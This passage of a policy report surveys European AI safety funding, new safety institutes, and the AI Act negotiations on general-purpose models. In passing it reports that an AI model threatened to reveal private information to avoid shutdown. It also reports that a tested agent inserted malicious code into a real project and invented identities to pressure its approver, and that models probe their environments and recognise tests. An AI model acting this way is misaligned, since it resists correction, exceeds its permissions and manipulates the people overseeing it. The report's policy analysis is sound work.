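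The first two criteria are directly relevant to loss of control. But they are broad headings that also apply to a credit-scoring program, and they include no method for overseeing a system that conceals what it is doing. CLAIRE and euRobotics also described "a race that we cannot afford to lose". People who fear loss of control usually think racing is part of the problem, because a company or country afraid of falling behind will cut its safety tests short.

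Three weeks later Hoos called for his ban on research aimed at AGI. The ban and the moonshot proposal are compatible if Europe can build strong general-purpose systems that stay well short of AGI. But the proposal has no limit on capability, and Hoos later said that developers usually can't tell in advance what a model will be able to do.

Other people use the same name for a different plan. In *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, treats safety, transparency and democratic accountability as paramount, alongside rapid innovation. In *CERN for AI*, it calls trustworthy AI an unsolved challenge and wants Europe to become a centre of safety research. The name can also refer to a shared computing facility, an institute that tests other people's models, or a laboratory that builds its own. A researcher's support for a CERN for AI is therefore very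 weak evidence of how seriously they take catastrophic risk.

### ELLIS and the academies

ELLIS, the machine-learning network, grew out of a 2018 open letter about Europe losing talent to American companies. It seems to have taken no public position on catastrophic risk, although some of its members have. That is normal for a scientific society, because hundreds of researchers would have to agree on a statement that many of them consider outside the society's purpose.

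Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, came closer in 2024, when it published a discussion paper whose title translates as "Generative AI, beyond euphoria and simple solutions". Ulrike von Luxburg, a machine-learning researcher in Tübingen, was one of the three professors who wrote it. The academy publishes such papers as the views of their writers, so this one is not the Leopoldina's own answer to the warnings.

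Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network run by the German academy of engineering, acatech, asked its members in 2025 how Europe could compete in AI. In the network's *AI in Europe*, Kristian Kersting recommends investing in systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, which he thinks would need less computing power and be easier to explain. Marius Lindauer, a machine-learning professor in Hanover, wants AI that supports people rather than replacing them, and complains that German culture is too averse to risk. Katharina Morik wants more money for the network of AI centres. She was answering a question about competition, and the same year she signed the call for international red lines on AI.

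### The Humboldt Professors' seven recommendations

The Alexander von Humboldt Professorship is Germany's best-funded research award, worth up to €5 million, and brings leading scholars from abroad to German universities. The holders who work on AI met in Aachen on 27 and 28 September 2023. Those present unanimously approved a list of requests, which the foundation published as Alexander von Humboldt Foundation's *Sieben Empfehlungen zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI) an die Deutsche Bundesregierung* (2023). They wanted the German government to:

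1. fund AI research broadly, including cognitive science, social science and ethics;
2. work towards technological independence, with spending to match the United States and China;
3. pay for large computing and data centres built specifically for AI;
4. continue the Humboldt Professorships in AI and attract more candidates who are not German;
5. fund AI proposals that the European Research Council had judged good enough but could not afford;
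6. set up a high-level body through which more AI researchers could advise ministers;
7. take advice from the Humboldt Professors themselves.

None of the seven concerns catastrophic risk. The English version contains neither the word "safety" nor the word "risk".

Yet three of the 20 professors named as supporters, Hoos, Hector Geffner and André Platzer, had signed the extinction statement four months earlier, publicly calling the risk of extinction a global priority. A fourth, the philosopher Vincent Müller, had worked with Nick Bostrom on a survey of AI researchers about existential catastrophe, and FAU's *AI recommendations for the German government* names him as one of the initiators. So at least four of the supporters knew the arguments well.

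Hoos said at the time that he hoped the recommendations would help the government spend its newly announced AI funding efficiently, "to avoid slipping further behind China and the USA". The wish for unanimity may also have shaped the recommendations, since every AI professor can support more computing power, but a sentence about extinction might have divided the group. Several of the requests would also have benefited the people making them, which is common in such documents and no reason to think the requests wrong.

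The omission is weak evidence of what the 20 professors believed but better evidence of their priorities, because they didn't ask for a professorship or a grant programme in AI safety, which they could have done without mentioning extinction.

### Europeans in the International AI Safety Report

The British government started the International AI Safety Report in 2023, and about 30 countries nominated experts to advise its writers. Germany appointed Antonio Krüger, the chief executive of DFKI, who was one of 96 experts who took part in the first full edition, according to DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Spain nominated the computer scientist Nuria Oliver, and France nominated Guillaume Avrin, who coordinated the French government's AI strategy. Yoshua Bengio and the other independent writers had the final say over the text, so the advisers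 didn't necessarily agree with every finding.

Krüger called the report a good and comprehensive survey, but he saw the greatest danger in faulty systems rather than in loss of control. Such systems could gradually influence society as they become part of everyday life. DFKI's press release mentions loss of control in one sentence, as a controversial point. Krüger wanted Germany and Europe to invest more in safety technology rather than try to contain the risks by regulation alone. He thought combining data-driven AI with formalised knowledge could make it more reliable. DFKI does research on trustworthy AI and would benefit from such investment.

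Few documents on loss of control can be traced to a government ministry as directly as the International AI Safety Report. In July 2025, members of the German parliament asked the government about tests in which an AI model had threatened to reveal private information to avoid being switched off. The government had no further information about those tests, but it named the report as one of its sources on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose models.

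A year after Krüger's comments, DFKI's spokesman, Karger, proposed in *The Brain is not the Benchmark* (2026) that the state and companies together spend €600 million on making AI reliable, so that German voters could trust a chatbot's answers during the 2029 election campaign. He based the figure on the cost of teaching 60 million voters to check those answers themselves, which he estimated at €10 each. This is a reasonable argument that the research would be worth the money, but it is not an estimate of what the research would cost.

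Karger wants AI output to be as dependable as a pocket calculator's. Dependable output would help doctors, journalists and voters, and would remove one source of accidents. It would do little against misuse, since attackers also want correct answers. It also would not prevent loss of control, because a system can be right about every fact and still pursue the wrong goal.

### What Germany spends

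The best official figures come from the same parliamentary exchange, the Bundesregierung's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025). The German government reported spending about €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary projects for safe and ethically responsible AI. It said that five university AI centres, which receive €50 million a year, also do this kind of research. When asked how much it had set aside in 2025 and 2026 for research on AI safety, especially on preventing dangerous autonomous behaviour, it gave no figure because budget negotiations were still under way.

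The project money fell by €1.5 million, or 16%, between 2023, the year of the open letters, and 2024. The drop could just mean that a few projects ended, but it suggests that the warnings of 2023 produced no quick increase in funding.

These are small sums within German AI funding. The research ministry planned to spend more than €1.6 billion on AI during one legislative period, according to Regensburger Nachrichten's *KI in Schulen*. Spread evenly over four years, that is €400 million a year, and the safe-and-responsible projects would be about 2% of that. The Cyberagentur, the federal agency for cybersecurity innovation, has allocated €25 million to four phases of a research competition on robust and secure machine learning. Three teams were taking part in 2025, starting with ways to protect the data that AI systems learn from.

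Germany made its largest institutional commitment only in 2026. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the National Security Council decided on 8 June to create the institute, more than two years after Germany had endorsed an international declaration in favour of such bodies. The institute began in Berlin as a "virtual" organisation, using staff from the federal cybersecurity office and the network regulator, and the government formally announced it on 31 August. According to Fame Systems, an IT company that reported on the launch, the digital ministry partly justified the institute by citing increasingly concrete risks from loss of control. The Humboldt Professors had left loss of control out of their requests to the German government in 2023.

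KIRA, a small German non-profit concerned with AI risks, had lobbied for such an institute since at least March 2025, according to its entry in the parliamentary lobby register (KIRA's *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Bitkom, the association of German digital companies, also supported the idea. In *AI Security Institute* (2026), it recommends at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that, to match the British institute. The lobbying came before the decision but may not have caused it. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, notes that the idea drew wider attention when Germans began to discuss whether attackers could use Anthropic's Mythos model against the country's banks.

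On 27 October the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or finances, according to the German Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

A large budget might also be hard to spend. Federally funded bodies in Germany generally cannot pay their staff more than comparable civil servants earn, and AI companies pay far more. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest setting the institute up as a state-owned company with an exemption from this rule, like the federal agency for breakthrough innovation. Bitkom proposes releasing the money only if the institute recruits top people. This would avoid spending public money on an institute that cannot hire them, but good candidates may hesitate to join if its funding depends on whether others join too.

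### INESIA and the French AI budget

France opened its institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit. It brings together four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the research institute Inria, the digital-regulation centre PEReN, and LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing (LNE, 2025). LNE had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, mostly for language, images and robots. According to Campus France, the government created no new legal structure.

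INESIA could therefore start quickly with experienced people. But its members have other work to do, and it has no separate published budget to compare with Britain's. Working out what France spends on testing the most advanced models would require knowing how many hours the four organisations devote to it.

Descriptions of INESIA's purpose also differ. Rimon Law's *The AI Race* puts the analysis of systemic risks to national security first, followed by support for regulation and tests of models' performance and reliability. The French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) presents the institute as one way to create public trust, in a passage about "taming" AI that also covers teachers and neighbourhood discussion cafés. The government calls INESIA a first in Europe, though Britain had opened its own institute in 2023. Inria had been working with the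 British institute on safety research, in a partnership described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes’ collaboration*.

After the release of ChatGPT, which also prompted the pause letter, France changed the priorities of its wider AI strategy to try to catch up. In 2021, planners had chosen to focus on embedded AI, which runs inside devices such as cars; frugal AI, which needs little energy and data; and trustworthy AI. In early 2023 France had only one company that built generative foundation models, so officials spent the first half of that year moving money into a new programme for generative AI, according to ActuIA's *After ChatGPT SNIA review as of December 7 2024*.

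France's court of auditors, the Cour des comptes (2025), found that the state had planned €1.1 billion for the strategy's 2023–2025 phase, a third less than first announced, and had used only 35% of it by 30 June 2025. The auditors divide the budget into higher education and research, generative AI, embedded and frugal AI, and adoption by companies, with no separate heading for safety. Some safety research surely falls under the first heading, and France had separately put about €45 million into Confiance.ai, a programme that helped manufacturers such as Airbus and Renault check AI components. The slow spending shows that announced money may not be spent on schedule, and a safety programme announced in 2023 might well have been two-thirds unspent two years later.

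### Brussels and the foundations

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has mainly funded AI safety research under the name "trustworthy AI". One network it funds, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), started in September 2022 and connects many ELLIS members. Its three main topics are guarantees of robustness, privacy in machine learning, and human oversight of automated decisions. ELSA chose these topics before ChatGPT and the open letters, so its work on oversight is not a response to either. In 2025 Horizon Europe also called for proposals on how to assess the capabilities and risks of general-purpose models.

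In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office invited bids worth about €9 million in total for technical help with AI safety. It divided the work into lots, one for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, one for loss of control, and others for cyberattacks and manipulation. This is procurement for a regulator, not a research grant, but it is the clearest case of European public money assigned to catastrophic risk by name.

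The Commission has much bigger plans for using AI. RAISE, a virtual institute, will supply scientists with computing power, data and funding. Its pilot phase is to receive €108 million, according to the parliamentary question *Strategien und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Nutzung künstlicher Intelligenz in Forschung* (Asar, Lübcke and colleagues, 2025). That is twelve times the value of the AI Office's safety contracts.

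Private donors have funded safety research on the continent too. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $590,000 to Wieland Brendel and $300,000 to Matthias Hein, both in Tübingen, to study why small changes to an image can fool a neural network. It made these grants under its programme on risks from advanced AI, while German ministries fund very similar work as IT security. The largest gift in Tübingen was for machine-learning research in general. The Hector Foundation, set up by a co-founder of the software company SAP, promised about €100 million over ten years for the ELLIS Institute there, which opened in 2023.

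### Professorships, groups and papers

In September 2026 Thilo Hagendorff complained that Germany had "not a single professorship" for AI safety in the narrow sense. He and his colleagues argued that independent testing of models needs people who can do it, and that Germany trains such people almost nowhere. Hagendorff leads a safety research group but doesn't hold a chair, so he has a personal interest in the matter. But his claim would be easy to refute by naming one such professor, and it fits the new institute's difficulty in finding staff.

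The shortage is not due to a lack of new AI chairs. Regensburger Nachrichten mentions 150 additional AI professorships, and several professors in Germany have titles close to safety. Among the Humboldt Professors, Marcus Rohrbach in Darmstadt works on "multimodal reliable AI", Aimee van Wynsberghe in Bonn on the applied ethics of AI, and Platzer in Karlsruhe on the logic of autonomous systems. Anne Lauscher in Hamburg is a professor of trustworthy AI. Hagendorff's "narrow sense" of safety excludes all four. Platzer is the hardest to exclude, because he develops methods for proving that a train or an aircraft controller can never enter a dangerous state.

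The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen is the closest thing Germany has to a centre for safety research in the narrow sense. Jonas Geiping has a group there, and Maksym Andriushchenko, who ran the past-tense experiments in Lausanne, now leads one on AI safety and alignment. Sahar Abdelnabi's group studies the security of AI agents and how they behave when they work together. All three joined after the open letters of 2023. None of their groups depends on a professorship with "safety" in its name, so Hagendorff's statement is compatible with the growth in Tübingen. But group leaders usually have fixed-term posts, while a professor with a chair can train students for 20 years.

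Publication counts give a rough idea of the continent's share of AI safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, around 2% of all AI research. About 40% of the safety articles had American authors and 18% had European ones. The observatory used a broad definition that includes robustness and fairness, so the shares might be quite different for papers on loss of control alone. The data also end in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, so they don't show any changes since then.

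### What counts as safety research

The German totals depend heavily on what one counts. The table adds up German federal money for one year, using the 2024 figures and spreading the Cyberagentur's €25 million over four years. Britain's AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year, according to Pralle and colleagues, or about €76 million at €1.15 to the pound.

| German money counted | Total per year | Compared with the British institute |
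|---|---|---|
| Projects on catastrophic risk only | no published figure | unknown |
| Projects on safe and responsible AI | €7.9 million | 10% |
| The same, plus the competition on robust machine learning | about €14 million | 19% |
| The same, plus all funding for the five AI centres | about €64 million | 84% |

Per inhabitant, this is between 9 and 76 cents a year in Germany, against about €1.10 in Britain. Germany does spend something, then, but the last row overstates how much, because most of what the five centres do is ordinary AI research. A fair comparison using that row would have to include British universities as well. The second row may also overstate the spending, because "responsible" covers a good deal of ethics and law.

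There are good reasons to count work on robustness and verification as relevant to catastrophic risk. Andriushchenko's rewording trick and the altered images that Brendel and Hein studied both work because a trained system can behave well on familiar inputs and badly on slightly different ones. Closing that gap would make a model harder to misuse and its training easier to trust. The Cyberagentur's work on protecting data bears on the poisoning attacks that worried El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê Nguyên Hoang in France. DFKI's centre for trusted AI studies when a person can still intervene in a running system, which is the central practical question in the loss-of-control problem.

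However, most of this work assumes that systems fail by accident. An engineer who proves that a car recognises pedestrians in fog has a specification, a known environment and a car that doesn't change its behaviour to pass the test. The agents of 2026 searched for weaknesses in their surroundings for days, and recent models often identify their situation as a possible test. Methods that work for the car may not work for these systems. DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security* describes an institute of the German Aerospace Center that works on technical standards, cybersecurity, autonomous vehicles and logistics. This work is useful, but it would be misleading to count the institute's whole budget as funding for research on catastrophic risk.

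A project is better judged by the failure it would help prevent than by its label. Research counts as work on catastrophic risk if it would make it harder for someone to cause mass harm with a capable model, or easier to notice, stop or correct a system that is working against its operators. By this test, DFKI's work on human oversight counts at least in part, whatever the researchers think about extinction. Karger's €600 million for correct answers mostly doesn't count. Platzer's proofs would count if they could be extended from trains to AI agents, which is still an open research question.

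Researchers also choose labels to suit their funders. "Trustworthy AI" appears in European funding calls, so European applicants use it, while an American applicant with the same idea might write "alignment". Governments also adjust their labels, as Britain did in 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The argument now affects the design of the German institute. Bitkom wants it to concentrate on the threats that the most advanced models pose to national security and technological sovereignty, and to leave data protection and AI ethics to other authorities. Wählisch says researchers at DFKI want it to cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in hospitals, workplaces and policing. Bitkom's plan suits its members, who would rather not have another body examining their products, but it is also better for a small institute. Several German authorities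 already deal with discrimination and data protection, and hardly anyone there can test whether a model would help to build a weapon or escape its test environment. The case for a broader remit would be stronger if the institute had €75 million a year and enough staff.

Even a budget like Britain's doesn't guarantee safety. In July 2026 an AI agent that the British institute was testing tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. Wählisch reports that the institute had given the agent internet access and wasn't actively monitoring it. A German institute that tests similar models will need to pay for people to monitor the tests as well as people to design them.

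With little extra work, funders could make the totals much harder to dispute. The AI Office's contracts already separate loss of control from cyberattacks and manipulation. If the German and French research ministries recorded which kind of failure each grant addresses, anyone could add up the categories they consider relevant, and a project on robust image recognition would no longer have to be counted either entirely as safety research or not at all.

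## The AI Act negotiations on general-purpose models, 2021 to 2023

The European Commission's AI Office buys expertise on loss of control because the EU's AI Act puts it in charge of supervising the most capable AI models. The Commission's first draft of the law, from April 2021, had no rules for such models. Lawmakers added rules over the next two and a half years, while some researchers argued for them and others against.

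EU laws start as proposals from the European Commission. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, each decide what they want to change. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed talks called trilogues to agree on one text, which Parliament and the Council must both approve.

### From uses to models

The Commission sorted AI systems by use. Software that ranks job applicants counted as high-risk, so its provider had to manage risks, keep documentation and make human oversight possible, while the provider of a spam filter had almost no obligations. A language model can do both jobs, and the company that trains it may not know what its customers will build with it.

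The Council began to work on this gap before ChatGPT existed. On 17 May 2022 the member states discussed a French text that defined general-purpose AI systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Council adopted its position on the whole Act on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), from Technology's Legal Edge, explains that this position did not apply the high-risk rules directly to general-purpose systems. The Commission would first study the effects and then specify in a later legal act how the rules should apply.

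Parliament went further and regulated the models themselves, known at the time as foundation models. Its version obliged developers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to have independent experts test their models. Negotiators for the Council of the EU said both approaches aimed to divide responsibility more fairly between the companies that make a model and those that build on it.

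Parliament's negotiators settled on this version in late April 2023, five weeks after the pause letter and a month before the extinction statement. The full Parliament approved it on 14 June. On 17 April, twelve members working on the Act had published a reply to the pause letter. They rejected its more alarmist statements but agreed that very powerful AI needed political attention, and promised rules suited to it. When the German parliament's digital committee held a hearing on generative AI on 24 May, the written questions to Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), included one about the letter. At the same hearing, Muller (2023), in *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, described proposals ranging from leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act to giving it a legal status of its own.

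Some of the strongest support for including these models in the Act came from people who disliked talk of extinction. Timnit Gebru, one of the sharpest critics of the pause letter, joined Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and others that spring in writing a policy brief, which argued that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and must not be exempt from the Act. More than 50 people and institutions endorsed it, according to MediaWell. Most of the brief's writers worked in the United States, but their position shows why support for these rules is weak evidence of a person's view of catastrophic risk.

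### LAION's two letters

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes data and models for anyone to use, feared that Parliament's rules would hurt open-source AI. In *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (28 April 2023), it asked Parliament to make sure that open-source developers could comply, with exemptions where appropriate, and to set rules in proportion to each model's actual risk. It also asked the EU to build public computing facilities where researchers could study large open models under controlled conditions.

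Many AI researchers in Germany supported the letter, including Bernhard Schölkopf in Tübingen, Antonio Krüger of DFKI, Kristian Kersting in Darmstadt, and Holger Hoos and Hector Geffner in Aachen. Sepp Hochreiter in Linz and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland also supported it. ELLIS, which seems to have taken no public position on catastrophic risk, supported the letter as an organisation.

Geffner had signed the pause letter a few weeks before, and he and Hoos signed the extinction statement a month later. They may have reasoned that outsiders can check an open model for dangers. LAION itself made this argument, and Heise's *Top researchers on the AI Act* reports that its supporters also found the category "general purpose AI" unclear. They wanted the law to distinguish between areas of application and between kinds of provider.

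LAION wrote to Parliament again on 21 September, this time with the backing of the ELLIS board, Yann LeCun, Kersting and Björn Ommer, among others. LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023) compares open models to the Linux operating system, whose weaknesses a worldwide community finds and repairs. The supporters asked lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

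The comparison with Linux fails when the danger is misuse, because someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and ignore later fixes. Hacker thought this risk so serious that he wanted to ban publishing very capable models. LAION's argument is stronger for smaller models, which add little to what an attacker can already do and which universities can afford to examine.

### Von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement

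On 13 September, between the summer vote and LAION's second letter, von der Leyen (2023) read the extinction statement to Parliament in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. This was the statement's most prominent mention in European politics. She proposed a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, similar to the UN's panel on climate change (ANSA, 2023). She also announced that AI start-ups would be able to train models on Europe's public supercomputers.

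The warning had reached the head of the Commission, but it is hard to find an effect on the Act. Parliament had voted three months earlier and the Council nine months earlier, and von der Leyen used the quotation to argue for an international panel, not a stricter law. Two months later, the governments of the EU's three largest countries still tried to remove the binding rules for models.

### The Franco-German-Italian paper

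By the end of October the negotiators seemed close to a two-tier compromise, with light duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. The compromise fell apart on 9 November at a meeting of a Council technical committee. Germany, France and Italy objected to any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*.

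On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated an alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the danger comes from how people apply AI systems, not from the underlying technology. They accepted rules for general-purpose systems but wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct for the models beneath them, and they opposed a two-tier approach.

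The only mandatory part was a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities, limits and results in tests for bias and security. A public body could check the cards, and companies could report violations. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them after an observation period and a further study if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct this.

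Jascha Bareis objected in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the proposal amounted to lofty principles with no external check and no sanctions. He exaggerated, since the proposal included a supervisory body and possible penalties later. But a developer who did nothing would have risked little for years. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter of Oxford pointed out that such a system mainly gives companies a reason not to comply.

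The three governments mentioned protecting foundation models against abuse, so the misuse argument had influenced them to some extent. They didn't mention loss of control, although all three had signed an international declaration about it at the British AI Safety Summit less than three weeks earlier.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Critics blamed the change of course on two start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. The fullest account comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that opposes corporate lobbying. Mistral, which had 22 employees, started in April 2023. Just over two months later, its representatives met the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act. Mistral's main lobbyist, the former minister Cédric O, had called for more regulation while in office in 2022, even if Europe's rules ended up different from America's. In 2023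 he helped organise a letter in which 150 companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including the chancellor, Olaf Scholz. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a retreat with the whole German cabinet. In lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should cover applications, not models. This became the government's position.

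The access is well documented, and few researchers can have had anything like it, but its effect is less certain. The Commission's 2021 draft was already based on regulating applications, and LAION's supporters had recommended this approach eight weeks before the three governments did. The German government could have taken the idea from any of these sources. Corporate Europe Observatory also quotes Stanislas Polu, founder of the French start-up Dust, who wrote after a dinner with President Macron that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. He may have been right about his influence, but the quoted message doesn't mention the AI Act.

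At *AI Act* (2023), a Science Media Center Germany press briefing on 7 December, Hacker attributed the governments' position partly to the fact that France and Germany were the only member states with promising foundation-model companies. He suspected that they also wanted to show investors that Europe stood for more than regulation. He thought this was a miscalculation, because far more European companies built on other people's foundation models than trained their own. If a model's developer had no duties, those companies would have to deal with its faults themselves.

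The sovereignty argument looked weaker after February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. The two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying for looser rules, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*.

### Researchers answer the three governments

Researchers who wanted binding rules had little time to respond. On 24 November Daniel Privitera, head of the non-profit KIRA, told Visser (2023, *AI Act*) that strict rules should apply only to the strongest models. Two days later Atomium, a European science and media organisation, sent an open letter to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Scholz. The expert signatories warned that companies regulating themselves might put profits before public safety (Davies 2023, *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*).

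The most detailed reply, signed by fourteen AI specialists, appeared on the website of *Le Monde* on 27 November. *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023) argues that foundation models are unreliable and that even their designers don't understand exactly how they work. If the law put nearly all the duties on companies that use such models, French manufacturers of cars, aircraft or medical devices would be responsible for faults that only the model's developer could fix. The signatories wanted documentation, risk management and regular testing by independent experts, as is normal in other advanced industries. They thought compliance would serve as a seal of quality for Europe's young model companies.

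The op-ed does not mention extinction, although Yoshua Bengio had signed the extinction statement and was one of the best-known people warning about it. The gravest harms it mentions are a flood of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents, and threats to democracy. Raja Chatila had long argued for binding rules on similar grounds. The fourteen may have disagreed about extinction, or thought that Macron's government would be more receptive to an argument about Airbus and Renault. Either way, counting only explicit mentions of catastrophe would miss Bengio's most direct intervention in the French debate.

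On 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government that weakening the Act or letting it fail would be a "historic failure", according to a Verfassungsblog post by Bareis. The post doesn't name the signatories, so it's unclear how many were German academics.

The negotiators had met again on 27 November but made no progress on foundation models, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports. The Commission had proposed a compromise, but Parliament would accept codes of practice only in addition to binding duties, according to Digital Watch. On 28 November the Spanish government, which chaired the Council, proposed another compromise. Two days later, even the German AI Association (2023), an industry group that had supported LAION's first letter, welcomed the search for a compromise.

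### A press briefing during the final talks

The last trilogue began on 6 December and lasted about 36 hours. Science Media Center Germany had planned a briefing for the next morning, expecting a result by then, but the negotiators were still talking. Jan Peters, an AI researcher at TU Darmstadt, was due to join the briefing but was ill. That left Hacker and Wachter, who are both lawyers, and the moderator acknowledged that the AI research perspective was missing.

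Wachter compared a foundation model to a mountain spring contaminated with lead, and argued that it makes no sense to force every household to install a filter while nobody cleans the spring. She answered the objection that developers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model by saying that a technology with unforeseeable uses is high-risk by definition.

Her comparison suits faults such as bias, which pass from a model into every product built on it. It suits misuse less well. Lead harms everyone who drinks it, but the same answer about chemistry helps both a student and a poisoner, so a developer can't remove the danger at the source without making the model less useful. She called for rules on applications as well as at the source.

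Hacker made an economic case for rules like Parliament's. Citing a study by The Future Society, the think tank that Nicolas Miailhe co-founded, he said that compliance would cost about 1% of an advanced model's development costs, or €600,000 for a €60 million model. The Future Society wanted such rules, so the estimate needs an independent check. But even if the true cost were five times as high, €3 million would hardly stop a company that could afford €60 million to develop a model. It could stop a much smaller developer, which is a good reason to give smaller developers lighter duties.

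Both lawyers mentioned dangers beyond discrimination. Hacker wanted all developers to take measures against the misuse of their models for malicious software, bioterrorism and chemical weapons. Neither lawyer discussed a model escaping human control. When the moderator asked whether legislators had listened enough to science, Wachter told Science Media Center Germany that they had not.

### What the law requires

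The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, and officials then worked on the exact wording until early February. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May (European Union, 2024). It entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*).

Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must:

- keep technical documentation about the model, its training and its tests, and give it to the authorities on request;
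- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless their model presents a systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread at scale. Under Article 55, providers of such models must also:

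- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* adds that providers should carry out the necessary evaluations before they first put the model on the market.

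The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) computing operations. The provider can try to show that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

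In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), Hacker welcomed the duties for the upper tier but called the lower tier "toothless", complaining that it lacked any rules on safety testing or cybersecurity. He thought only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models exceeded the upper tier's threshold at the time, and recommended lowering it to 10²⁴ to cover GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude as well.

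The AI Act mentions loss of control only in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Recitals help courts and officials interpret the articles but do not create duties of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 110* says that international approaches have identified a need to pay attention to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, discrimination, disinformation, and models that copy themselves or train other models, but it does not use the word "extinction".

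### Measuring a model against the threshold

Developers usually estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. They use six because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter.

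Meta published both figures for some of its models. The largest version of Llama 2, from July 2023, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

This is about a twelfth of the threshold, so the Act does not presume that the model poses a systemic risk. The largest version of Llama 3.1, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

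6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is nearly four times the threshold. Meta would therefore have to notify the Commission, and publishing the model openly would not exempt it.

A different compute threshold would have changed which models the upper tier covered. Spain had originally proposed 10²⁶ operations, which would have excluded Llama 3.1. Under Hacker's 10²⁴, Llama 2 would still have fallen just below the upper tier. But he also recommended a ban on publishing models trained with around 10²³ operations, which would have covered Llama 2, a model many European researchers were using. At the press briefing three days earlier he had suggested 10²⁴ for the ban, so he doesn't seem to have been very sure where to set the threshold.

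Wachter doubted that compute was the right measure. She said that small models can also spread disinformation and that lawmakers should look at the risk itself. Hacker agreed in principle but thought that nobody could yet test models well enough to do so, and that compute was an acceptable substitute as long as the presumption could be overturned in both directions. His answer is sensible for a first filter, because the number of operations is known before the model is finished, whereas a dangerous ability may be discovered only after release. But as training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models.

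### Three explanations for the outcome

Scientists' warnings, older European ideas about product safety and fundamental rights, and industrial policy could each help explain the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Each explanation implies different dates and wording for the rules.

| Text | Date | Object of the rules | Harms named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft | April 2021 | AI systems, by use | Health, safety, fundamental rights |
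| Council's position | December 2022 | General-purpose systems that may become part of high-risk ones | The same |
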